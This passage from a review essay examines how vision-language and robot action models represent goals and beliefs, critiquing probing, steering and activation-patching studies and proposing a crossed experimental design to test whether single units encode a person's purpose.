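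Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, using its activation at the last position in the input. They used 148 samples, a quarter of them for validation, and kept another 500 for testing the models' answers. From the middle layers onwards, the probes on many heads separated correct from incorrect samples well. They conclude that the models represent the beliefs of different agents.

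The samples allow a simpler explanation. For open-door stories, the correct and incorrect samples both use the full video, but the correct one is paired with the statement that white is in the purple room, and the incorrect one with the statement that white is in the red room. For closed-door stories, the correct sample uses a video limited to what yellow saw, and the incorrect one uses the full video.

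Suppose both closed-door samples come with the statement that white is in the red room. This agrees with yellow's limited video, where white was last seen entering that room, but conflicts with the full video. Text and video then agree in every correct sample and conflict in every incorrect one, so a probe could classify them all correctly by detecting whether text and video agree, with no information about what yellow believes. If the full video came with a statement that matches it, text and video would agree in both closed-door samples, but the probe could still tell them apart because only one of the videos has a hidden part.

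Li and colleagues also show that activations in one sensitive head form four clusters, for correct and incorrect samples in open-door and closed-door stories. The same clusters could appear if the head encoded only whether the text and video agree and whether the door is shut. A better test would always use the full video and change only a statement about yellow's belief. In the closed-door story, "Yellow thinks white is in the red room" is true, even though the video shows white in the purple one. A probe that detects only whether the text and video agree should misclassify this statement.

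Earlier work on text alone makes the belief explanation more plausible, because there is no video for the text to agree with. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports probes on attention heads in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B that could read both a character's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer, though they tended to favour the observer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering the models along the directions the probes found also changed performance on tasks other than the one used to train the probes. But stories can contain cues of their own, such as the statement in GridToM's descriptions that yellow "cannot see anything happening outside the green room".

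To steer the models, Li and colleagues added ασθ to the output of the heads with the most accurate probes, where θ is the probe's direction, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α sets the steering strength. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had both the video and the description.

| Model | Open door | Closed door | Both versions of a story |
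|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, steered | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 |

Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video almost never got both versions of a story right. A model whose answers didn't depend on the door would do the same, because it would give the same answer to both versions and only one can be correct. Steering raised the rate to 22.0 percent, but independent coin flips would reach 25 percent. The gains of about 10 points on each version separately are better evidence that steering helped.

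The steered results for Qwen2-VL are inconsistent. If it answered 60.4 percent of the open-door versions and 97.4 percent of the closed-door versions correctly, it must have got both right for at least 57.8 percent of the stories, but the reported figure is 31.2 percent. The figures may come from different steering settings. The last column, which shows a gain of 7.6 points, is safer to rely on.

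Without the written description, the steered models scored between 51 and 55 percent on each version, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models therefore seem to have got most of their usable information about yellow's belief from the text.

### Goals in first-person videos

In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 24 frames of real first-person video, a question and several possible answers, but no description of the video. The questions come from the EgoToM benchmark and separately cover the goal, beliefs and next action of the person filming. In one video, the person is painting a bench, and the correct answer to the question about their goal is to finish painting the playground equipment.

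The team probed every attention head in LLaVA-Next-Video and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL for vision and reasoning. For vision, they compared the original video with a version they had subtly altered to make the model answer wrongly, keeping the question the same. For reasoning, they compared the correct answer with the wrong ones for the same video.

Heads that separated the original from the altered videos were spread over many layers. Heads that separated correct from wrong answers were mostly in the middle layers for goals, beliefs and actions alike, and the separation weakened in later layers. Liu and colleagues show each head's accuracy in a heat map rather than as a number. When they plotted the activations for goals in two dimensions, some wrong answers overlapped with correct ones.

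A goal probe in this study detects whether a proposed goal fits the video, which is similar to the agreement between text and video in GridToM. Liu and colleagues find that the activations differ between goals, beliefs and actions, which is evidence against a single signal for "this answer fits". But the questions and answers are also worded differently in the three tasks, and that alone could change the activations.

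A model may be able to answer many of the goal questions just by recognizing what the person is doing. In the benchmark's own comparison, models given only the question and the possible answers chose the right goal 15 to 35 percent of the time, so the video clearly matters. But GPT-4-Turbo was right 83 percent of the time with the full video and 78 percent with only the last action. The largest version of VideoLLaMA2 scored 85 and 83 percent, although some smaller models lost 20 points or more. A model that has learned what people usually want when they hold a paintbrush could do well on these questions.

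Liu and colleagues made steering vectors from both comparisons. The vision vector is the average difference between activations for original and altered videos. For reasoning, they trained small networks to move the activations for wrong answers towards those for correct ones. They built the vectors from 30 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy in percent.

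| Steering | Goal | Belief | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| Random vector | 62.1 | 39.2 | 25.4 |
| Vision only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Reasoning only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| Both | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Both, reversed | 50.6 | 20.6 | 10.1 |

The vision vector alone produced 11.7 of the 13 points gained on goals, but it came from comparing clean and altered videos rather than goals. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the model using the visual input better. Because the alterations were designed to cause wrong answers, the vector may also push the model towards correct answers more directly. The vision vector hardly helped with beliefs or actions, where nearly all of the gain came from reasoning.

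Qwen2.5-VL was already close to human accuracy on goals, at 86.9 percent, and steering raised this to 88.9 percent. Steering with the vision vector alone gave the same result. On beliefs, steering raised the model's accuracy from 35.6 to 42.0 percent, far below the 72 percent that people reached.

### Better answers and what a direction means

Reversing the directions made LLaVA-Next-Video's answers much worse, while random vectors changed them very little, which is good evidence that the directions affect how the model answers. But the directions separate correct answers from incorrect ones rather than one goal from another. "She wants to eat" is correct for the woman with the walnut, and "he is testing the tool" is correct for the factory worker. A direction for correct answers should respond the same way to both, whereas a unit for the intention to eat should respond only to the woman's.

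GridToM has a similar problem. Li and colleagues added the same vector to every story, although the right answer is "purple" when the door is open and "red" when it is shut. The vector therefore can't contain yellow's belief and can only change how the model handles information it already has, perhaps by giving more weight to the door. The reasoning vectors in the video-only study do vary with the input, but their training target was still the activation for a correct answer.

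Steering can also improve a model's answers by making it more likely to give one. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL to describe goals in its own words, steering raised the share of informative answers from 14.2 to 45.9 percent, as judged by two language models. The share of answers without false claims hardly changed, rising from 76.1 to 78.2 percent. For the painting video, the unsteered model answered that the video gave no information about the person's goals, while the steered model answered that the person was in a park painting a bench, which is an action and not a goal.

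Liu and colleagues also applied the vectors from EgoToM to another benchmark, MMToM-QA, without retraining. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on belief questions rose from 47.0 to 64.3 percent. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture reasoning about mental states rather than shortcuts specific to one dataset. The transfer makes a dataset-specific shortcut less likely, but a vector that helps the model check an answer against a video should also transfer.

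A more specific test would train a probe to separate "eat" from "test the tool" and steer along that direction while the model processes a single clip. If the direction represents the woman's purpose, steering should change both the model's answer about why she is cracking the nut and its prediction of what she will do with the kernel. A direction for dinner tables could cause the same two changes, so the researcher should also ask the model what is in the room. If steering makes it report a table that isn't there, the probe has probably found the table cue instead of her purpose.

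## Do models that follow instructions or control robots represent their own goals?

A robot told to crack a walnut has a task of its own, while a robot watching a woman crack one may recognise her intention. Both cases involve an opened nut, so a probe that decodes "crack the nut" from a model's activations might be detecting either the robot's task or the woman's intention.

A model's task can differ from the intention of a person it sees. For example, a user might show a VLM a picture of the woman and ask how many shells are on the table. The model's task is to count shells, while the woman wants to eat. If the user then asks a different question about the same picture, the activity of a unit that represents the task should change, but not that of a unit that represents her intention. One unit could represent a goal whether it is the model's or the woman's, much as a mirror neuron is active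 both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. The model would then need other units to track whose goal it is.

A model's own task is easier to study than the intention of a person it observes, because researchers set the task in words and can change the instruction without changing the picture. They can rarely change an observed person's intention in the same way, because a different intention usually comes with a different video.

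### Marking the objects that matter

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested whether a question changes how a vision-language model represents an image. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and put the question before the image. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so a question after the image couldn't change the image's representation.

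Most images contained three coloured shapes, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. If the question is "How many shapes are red?", only the heart is relevant. The team trained probes on the activations at each object's position to predict whether the object was relevant. Accuracy was near chance (50 percent) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance when the team removed the question, or replaced it with a description of all the objects or of three objects that were not in the image.

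Song and colleagues conclude that the question causes the change, and that merely mentioning an object doesn't. The first part is well supported, but the controls can't establish the second, because a description of all three objects gives the model no way to single out the relevant one. A fairer control would mention only the red heart, without asking about it. Questions about position partly address this problem, because the probes could still identify the relevant shape when the question didn't name it, as in "What shapes are above the green square?"

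To test whether the model uses this information, the team computed the average difference between an object's activations when it was relevant and when it wasn't, then added this vector to the activations of other objects. For example, if the question is how many green shapes there are and there is one, adding the vector to a blue cross should change the answer to 2, and subtracting it from the green shape should change the answer to 0. In Qwen2.5-VL, these interventions changed the answer as expected for about 60 percent of counting questions and nearly all yes-or-no and position questions.

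Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. A large enough random change can turn "yes" into "no" by damaging the object's representation, so the team excluded steering strengths at which random vectors began to work. Vectors from one kind of question usually worked for the others, but those from position questions worked poorly for counting. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on photographs. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general way of marking the object that a question is about.

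Song and colleagues found that, in later layers, the question also strengthens particular attributes in each object's representation, mainly colour when the prompt is about colour and shape when it is about shape. When the team froze the relevant object's activations from a given layer onwards, the model's preference for the correct answer weakened. But freezing blocks every later change to the object's representation, so the test can't show that the strengthened attributes alone were responsible.

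The mark represents the model's task only in a limited sense, because it identifies what a question is about but not why anyone is asking. It also has no clear connection to people's goals. One could test for a connection by showing the woman reaching for the walnut while the question is about the tablecloth. If the mark still appeared on the walnut, the model might be using the same direction for its own task and her goal.

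### A movement from another scene

Unlike a model answering a question, a robot has to keep working towards an outcome while its surroundings change. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines what happens inside VLAs during more than 420,000 trial runs, nearly all of them in simulation. The latest version covers five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and includes ACT, a robot model without language, as a control. An earlier conference submission counted ACT as a sixth VLA, and some of its results differ.

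π0.5 contains a VLM called PaliGemma, which processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network called the action expert, which uses PaliGemma's activations to generate 50 small movements at a time. Probes for the robot's current goal were 56.4 percent accurate in PaliGemma's first layer, 76.4 percent at layer 13 and 68.9 percent in the last layer. In the action expert, accuracy started at 64.0 percent, peaked at 66.4 and ended at 62.6. Goals are therefore somewhat easier to read from PaliGemma. Some of this accuracy may come from the arm itself, because its position can reveal the goal once it has started to move.

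Grant and colleagues also sorted PaliGemma's neurons into categories by comparing the neurons' weights with words. They assigned 40.3 percent of neurons in the last layer to motion verbs such as "pick" and "push", up from 25.8 percent in the first. This result looks very different from that of the search for multimodal neurons in other VLMs, which found few for actions. However, the method put almost 97 percent of the last layer's neurons into one of five categories, so many of the labels probably describe weak associations.

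The team then tested whether the action expert uses the goal information it contains. In its last layer, 20 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough to tell goals apart fairly well. The researchers copied these 20 dimensions from a run with one goal into a run with another. The robot still completed its original task every time for three of the five pairs of goals, and in 67 percent of runs for a fourth. But copying 15 dimensions associated with the direction of movement had equally little effect, so both changes may have been too small to matter. The result therefore doesn't show that the robot ignores the goal dimensions.

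A much larger intervention had a dramatic effect. The researchers recorded the action expert's activations while the robot carried out task A, then wrote them over its activations, moment by moment, while it attempted task B. They compared the resulting movement, a, with the robot's normal movements for the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B).

Here cos is cosine similarity, so Δ is positive when the robot moves more like it would in task A. π0.5 followed task A in 99.6 percent of 1,968 runs and completed task B in 2.6 percent. Random activations of the same size made it follow task A about half the time, as expected by chance.

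With the copied activations, the robot moved to where the can of soup and the basket had been in the old scene. Grant and colleagues call this a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a stored movement tied to fixed positions in the robot's workspace. If the activations had encoded a goal, such as putting the soup in the basket, the robot should have looked for both objects in the new scene.

They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, using a task with blocks and a task with a soft toy. The copied activations determined what the arm did in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the copied activations, the arm reached for the object's original position in all 50 runs. The gripper picked up another block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air.

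These results are convincing evidence that the copied activations encode a movement, but weaker evidence about how the robot normally chooses one. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. By that stage, the model has already mostly turned the scene and the instruction into a movement, so the new scene can hardly change the outcome. Even a robot that pursued its goals flexibly would probably repeat an old movement if researchers overwrote its final layers.

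The choice of tasks also limits what the simulated result can show. By the paper's count, 1,614 of the runs used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that share one scene. The objects for task A are still in their usual places in that scene, so a robot with goal A would move the same way as one that only follows task A's path. The tests with the real arm and the displaced object better distinguish these two explanations, though they still involve the final layers.

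Moving the objects is a fairer test of flexibility than changing the model's activations. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark in which moving objects slightly reduced the success rate of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, to zero. A third, π0.5, succeeded in at most 38 percent of runs. VLAs trained on the original scenes usually succeed there in more than 90 percent of runs. The instruction stayed the same and the objects were still visible, so a robot with a flexible goal should have adjusted its reach. This is the best reason to think that these models depend heavily on stored movements.

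π0.5 isn't completely inflexible, however. In the experiment with the real arm, it reached for the displaced object when nobody interfered with its activations. It seems able to adapt a learned movement to some changes in the scene, while failing at others that look just as minor to a person.

Results for the other VLAs vary considerably. The movement followed the copied activations in only 57.0 percent of cases in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 percent in SmolVLA. In X-VLA, it did so in 39.5 percent of all moments. That figure rises to 99.8 percent, similar to π0.5's, if we exclude the 60 percent of moments when the movement was about equally close to both tasks. Even π0.5 was less consistent on long tasks. When Grant and colleagues compared the overall shape of the arm's path in 24 such runs, the path was closer to task A in only 45.8 percent of them.

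### How much the instruction matters

A robot can succeed without using its instruction if the image already makes the task clear. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. In LIBERO-Object, the objects in view usually suggest which task to do. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to choose between them. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

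| Model | Object, with instruction | Object, without | Goal, with instruction | Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction when the image alone shows what the task is. Without an instruction, π0.5 lost about two-thirds of its success, and SmolVLA failed all 500 of its Object runs. So VLAs do not all ignore language in such cases.

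The earlier submission of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* made roughly that claim, calling language "behaviorally ignored" when vision identifies the goal. But it also reported that π0.5 never succeeded without an instruction. The later version reports new figures for π0.5 and concludes, more mildly, that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than the image when the scene reveals the goal.

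Information from the instruction does reach the later layers of all five models. Probes on those layers identified the type of prompt, such as correct, blank or negated, with more than 99 percent accuracy. But when the prompt told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. It seems to use the instruction as a label for a familiar task and ignore the "not". This probably reflects a gap in the training data, since robots rarely learn from instructions that forbid something.

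The clearest evidence that VLAs represent their own goals comes from an experiment on PaliGemma. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, which left π0.5 without a stated goal in a scene that allowed several. It completed the task the researchers had chosen in 12 of 150 runs, compared with 139 when it received the real instruction. They then took the average difference between PaliGemma's activations for the real instruction and for the filler, and added it to the model's activations at layer 2.

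With this direction, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs. It succeeded in 6 runs with a random direction and in 2 with a direction for another task. Each direction therefore selects a particular task rather than just improving the robot's performance in general. Similar edits to the language pathway worked in X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which handles images and instructions in the same network that controls its movements.

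The researchers calculated each direction from runs in the same scene where they tested it. The direction could therefore represent an outcome, such as soup in the basket, or just identify which of ten familiar instructions applies. Moving the basket would help distinguish these possibilities. If the direction represents the outcome and the rest of the model can act on it, the robot should put the soup in the basket's new position. If the robot fails, the direction might still represent the outcome, because the action expert may be unable to produce the necessary movement.

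A study by Quanyi Li, which Grant and colleagues cite, found that blending π0's activations for two instructions made the VLA combine the two behaviours into a task it hadn't learned. But π0 also associated the names of objects with the places where they had been during training, so it apparently still relied on familiar positions.

### Changing the words

Testing a robot with a blank instruction can't show which words the robot uses. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) changed the instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, used more general words such as "fruit" for "apple", reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named an object that wasn't in the scene, or removed the instruction altogether. They tested the models on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of long tasks,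 so no robot carried out the changed instructions.

The team used activation patching to locate where the words affect the action expert. They restored the original instruction's activations at one layer and measured how much this altered the error between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. Doing this for every layer is slow, so they mostly used an approximation called attribution patching:

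effect ≈ (a_original − a_changed) · ∇M.

Here a_original and a_changed are the layer's activations under the two instructions, M is the error, and ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the activations. The approximation assumes that this rate stays constant between the two values.

The approximation closely matched full activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but not for π0.5 (0.089). The two methods gave effects of opposite sign when the researchers reversed a direction. The detailed findings about where π0.5 uses language are therefore unreliable wherever they depend on the approximation, and GR00T's results deserve more weight.

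In GR00T, reversing directions had the largest effects, mostly in the early layers. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This would be odd if the model used the noun to decide what to reach for, since "walnut" and "nut" can refer to the same thing but "walnut" and "umbrella" can't. The most likely explanation is that the model can usually tell from the picture which object to handle, while a word such as "left" adds information that the picture lacks.

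The study can't show whether the models understood the changed instructions, because it compared every output with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate, a model should move away from the demonstrated path whether it understands the change perfectly or is merely confused. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and suggest letting the robot act on the new instruction, or comparing its movement with one that would be correct for that instruction.

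They also compared GR00T's activations under the original and changed instructions using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations group inputs. Reversing the directions in the instructions barely changed this measure, though it greatly changed the model's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words for opposite directions have very similar representations. CKA also ignores any shift that is the same for every input, so it could miss a consistent change from "left" to "right".

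Wulff and Cangelosi consider their results for π0.5 consistent with those of Grant and colleagues, who they say found that VLAs work almost entirely from vision. They cite the March 2026 version, and the later figures fit that description less well. The choice of tasks also matters, because π0.5 still completes 56.6 percent of LIBERO-10, the long tasks that Wulff and Cangelosi used, without any instruction. Changing a few words would probably have more effect on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot rarely succeeds without an instruction.

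### Models that watch and models that act

None of these experiments tested whether a robot model could recognise another agent's goal. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two separate models, one for recognising actions and one for performing them. ViCLIP is a contrastive model that matches videos with descriptions. ARP is a robot controller that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "take the steak off the grill", and predicts the next position of the gripper.

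Contrastive training, which left both models unchanged, produced two linear maps that convert ViCLIP's vector for a video and ARP's vector for an action into a shared space. A video and an action counted as a match if they had the same instruction. On new examples, the closest match had the right instruction more than 60 percent of the time. Matching improved quickly early in the two models' training, and was better for actions that the models recognised or carried out correctly.

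Zhu and colleagues connect this with Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that both models encode the instruction. ARP receives it as input, and ViCLIP learns to match videos with it. The objects could also explain the similarity, because a steak and a grill suggest the same task whether the model watches or acts. A test for shared goals would need pairs with the same outcome but different objects, movements and wording.

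ViCLIP and ARP are separate networks that share no neurons, so the result also doesn't show that the same units serve both abilities. The linear maps can also combine thousands of values before the comparison. The result is more like the shared structure that Zhao and Schieber found across groups of neurons in monkeys than like a single mirror neuron.

Zhu and colleagues next trained the two models together, with an added loss that made their vectors more alike. Across 18 simulated tasks, ViCLIP's accuracy at recognising actions rose from 71.6 to 74.9 percent, and ARP's success at carrying them out rose from 85.3 to 88.8 percent. The gains were uneven. Success at sorting shapes rose from 49.3 to 66.7 percent, but success at screwing in a light bulb fell from 92.0 to 88.0 percent.

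The size of the gain also depends on training details. With two other temperature settings for the contrastive loss, ARP reached 86.7 and 87.0 percent, less than two points above the original model. Matching examples only by general type, such as opening any drawer, gave ARP almost no advantage. The models benefited more from matching exact instructions, such as opening the top drawer. This suggests that examples with the same instruction shared useful details about objects and positions, which are part of an immediate goal but don't reveal any further purpose.

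In a much smaller study, *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation*, Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a single model inspired by mirror neurons. They used recordings of a simulated arm that either grasped an object or moved it. The model received camera images and joint angles from a few moments and had to predict them at other moments, without action labels. The researchers then froze the model and trained a classifier to tell the two actions apart.

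In the original model, the classifier could identify the action from the end of the movement, but not from the beginning alone. After the team added an attention mechanism, which lets the model give some moments more weight than others, the classifier could also identify the action from the beginning. A simpler network that only reconstructed its input stayed at chance. Prediction can evidently lead a model to encode what an arm is about to do.

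With only two actions, however, any early difference in how the arm moves would distinguish them. The classifier's labels also describe types of action, and every recording comes from the model's own simulated arm. The experiment therefore shows that a model can anticipate how a movement will end, but not whether it would recognise the same goal in another agent or after a different approach.

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks to play Frog and Toad, a cooperative game with two agents, either of which could be in distress. Wyrick reports that networks of a suitable size developed similar activity for their own distress and their partner's, and describes this as empathy-like circuits that support cooperation.

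The dissertation suggests that limited capacity encourages a network to use the same units for itself and others. This is plausible and worth testing in larger models. But distress in this game is a loss of energy, a condition rather than a goal, and a shared unit might just respond to low energy in either character. An experiment in one small game can show that such overlap is possible, but it gives little reason to expect the overlap in a VLA or to call it empathy.

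### Telling a robot why

The instructions in these robot experiments mostly name an action, an object and a place. They seldom explain why anyone wants the result, so the robots can do well without representing a purpose. Better training data could make them rely more on language. CAST, a 2026 method cited by Grant and colleagues, adds counterfactual instructions to robot datasets, which improves instruction following, according to the paper's title. When the same scene can go with several instructions, a robot can't rely on the picture alone.

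Developers could also add purposes to instructions, for example by changing "crack the walnut" to "crack the walnut so that she can eat it". If the robot then succeeded more often, it might be using the purpose, but the extra words might also have helped it identify the object or the task. A sensible change of plan would be more informative. If the nutcracker breaks and there is a bowl of shelled walnuts nearby, a robot that uses the purpose should offer her one of those, while a robot whose purpose is to demonstrate nutcrackers should look for another tool.

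## Which experiment would separate the two readings for a single unit?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested how a single unit responds to the sight of an action, its sound and its purpose while varying the purpose independently of the cues that usually accompany it. The design below is therefore a proposal that combines methods researchers have so far used separately.

In the closest existing study, *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) gave a video classifier called ViViT two ten-second bowling clips, one where the ball hits the pins and one where it rolls into the gutter. ViViT labels both "bowling", but its activations differ. Copying the output of a single component from the strike run into the gutter run recovered between 38 and 60 percent of the difference in the final layer. This measure mainly compares the size of the two changes, so a patch that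 moved the activations in a largely different direction could still score well. With only one pair of clips, a probe could tell them apart perfectly from the first layer, and Chereddy accepts that the background might explain the results. Both bowlers also presumably want to hit the pins, so the clips differ in outcome but not in goal, and a unit for the bowler's goal should respond to both in the same way.

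### Choosing the unit and the model

Researchers would start with ordinary clips and look for units that respond to a silent video of nut-cracking, to the sound of the crack alone and to words about eating. They would then need to test those units on different clips, because some would have been selected by chance. With a test that gives a false positive one time in a thousand, about 350 of LLaVA 1.5's roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons would pass even if none had anything to do with purposes. Almost all of these would fail on new clips.

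The new clips should also come from another source. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which the examples that most activated a single neuron suggested conflicting meanings in different datasets. A neuron that seems to track eating in cooking videos might turn out to track hands near faces in home videos.

The choice of model is harder. Qwen2.5-Omni accepts pictures, sound and words, but its developers haven't released its training data, so outsiders can't count how often things occurred together in it. The CLIP models trained on LAION-400M have public training data but don't process sound. Researchers would probably have to train a small audio-visual model on public videos, which they would need for the last step anyway.

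### Crossing the purpose with the cues

In ordinary videos, people who crack nuts to eat them are usually near other food. A crossed design removes this link by showing each combination of purpose and setting equally often. Suppose a woman cracks a walnut either to eat it or to demonstrate the nutcracker, with or without other food nearby. The table gives invented average activations for three units and what researchers would calculate from them.

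| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, food in view | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eat, no food | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Demonstrate, food in view | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Demonstrate, no food | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eat minus demonstrate, natural video | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Effect of purpose, crossed design | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Effect of food, crossed design | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The natural-video row is calculated assuming that food is in view in 90 percent of eating clips and 10 percent of demonstrations. Unit A's average for eating is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, and its average for demonstrating is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5, a gap of 5.0. Unit B's gap is 5.8, so in natural video both units appear to encode the intention to eat.

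The crossed design gives all four conditions equal weight. Unit A now averages 5.5 for eating and 4.5 for demonstrating, so the purpose changes its activation by only 1, while the food changes it by 5. For unit B, the purpose changes the activation by 5 and the food changes it by 1.

With these frequencies, the gap in natural video is

gap = P + (0.9 − 0.1) × F,

where P is the effect of the purpose and F is the effect of the food. A gap of 5 could come from P = 5 and F = 0, or from P = 0 and F = 6.25, and a larger sample of natural video wouldn't show which. Sorting the natural clips by whether food is in view would help. But only one clip in ten would break the usual pattern, and researchers can sort only by cues they have thought of.

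Unit C responds only when someone cracks a nut to eat it and other food is in view. On average, purpose and food seem to affect its response about equally, but purpose makes a difference of 6 with other food in view and none without it. Researchers should therefore compare the two purposes separately in each setting. Unit C most likely responds to a familiar scene, because a unit for the intention to eat should also respond when no other food is in view.

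The experiment doesn't need many clips. If the activation has a standard deviation of 4 across clips, then using 64 clips per condition gives each effect a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 1 from an effect of 5.

It is harder to convey the purpose without giving the unit a new cue. Each clip could begin with a card that states a rule, such as "Green light: eat the walnut. Red light: demonstrate the nutcracker." A lamp then lights up in front of the woman, and she cracks the nut. Half the cards reverse the colours. Every clip therefore mentions both purposes, each colour is paired equally often with each purpose, and only the card and the lamp together reveal her purpose. Clips with the same setting can use identical frames of the cracking.

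A unit could still pass the test by tracking which words on the card the lamp lights, whatever the woman wants. Some clips should therefore convey her purpose without words, for example with a bowl of shelled walnuts that she ignores. Researchers also have to check that the model can answer questions about her purpose in these clips. If it can't, they can conclude very little from a unit that responds equally to both purposes.

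The same opening could be followed by a silent video of the cracking, the sound of the crack over a blank screen, or the sentence "She squeezes the nutcracker." A multimodal unit for the intention to eat should respond more strongly in all three cases when the opening indicates eating. The opening also provides information about why someone cracked the nut, which nobody can tell from the sound alone.

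A full experiment would also vary the room, the object, the movement and the sound. With two versions of each, two purposes, and food or no food, there are 64 combinations. The objects could be a walnut and a tin of beans, and the movements could come from normal and reverse pliers. The soundtrack could be the real crack or the sound of tearing paper, timed to the squeeze.

### Matching what the model has seen

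Even in a crossed design, some combinations will appear more often in the model's training data than others. A woman eating in a kitchen, for example, is a more common sight than a woman demonstrating a nutcracker there. Unit B could therefore show an effect of purpose only because it responds to common combinations.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing combinations with similar pointwise mutual information in the training data. Qu and Xie mention an extension of PMI to more than two things, called specific correlation:

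s = ln [ p(c₁, …, cₙ) / (p(c₁) × … × p(cₙ)) ].

Suppose a set of 1,000 clips contains 50 with nut-cracking, 200 in kitchens and 80 with eating, and 24 clips have all three. The specific correlation is ln [0.024 / (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.08)], or about 3.4. The set also has 100 clips at shop counters and 20 with demonstrations, and 3 clips show someone demonstrating a nutcracker at a counter, which again gives about 3.4. A unit that tracks this statistic should respond about equally to both combinations, while a unit for the intention to eat should respond more to the kitchen clips.

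The kitchen combination is still eight times as common, so researchers should match raw counts too. They could also include actions that people demonstrate more often than they do for themselves. A unit that tracks familiarity would then show the opposite results from one that tracks the intention to eat.

Matching one pair of concepts isn't enough, because the rest of the scene apparently matters as well. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over all pairs of words in the captions instead of using only the two main concepts, the gap in CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images grew from 14 points to 18.

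Captions often leave out sounds and reasons, so they are an imperfect source for the counts. Researchers could instead estimate them by having people label a random sample of the training clips, but they would still be matching only the things they decided to label.

### Failures, accidents and new combinations

A second crossed design varies whether the woman is trying to open the nut and whether it opens. A unit that encodes her immediate goal should respond whenever she is trying, even if the shell holds, while a unit that encodes the nut breaking should respond whenever it breaks, even if she stepped on it by accident. Chereddy's clips show successful and failed attempts, but not an accidental strike.

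The test should also include combinations that never occur in the training data, such as a hungry man who opens a walnut with a car jack. These need their own group because their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. If a unit responds to one of them, the response can't come from training on that exact combination. It might still come from training on similar ones, such as a walnut in a vice, so researchers should check the training data for these too.

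### Patching between matched scenes

These comparisons show what a unit responds to, but not whether it affects the model's answers. To test that, researchers can take two clips that differ only in the woman's purpose and patch the unit's activity from one clip into the model's run on the other. If the model then changes its answer about why she is cracking the nut, the unit affects that answer.

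*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how informative this method can be with text. The team mainly tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, Bob fills his with beer, and then Carla fills hers with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In the matched story, Carla goes first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is "tea". The team took the activations at the last position before the answer in the matched story and copied them into the original story, one layer at a time.

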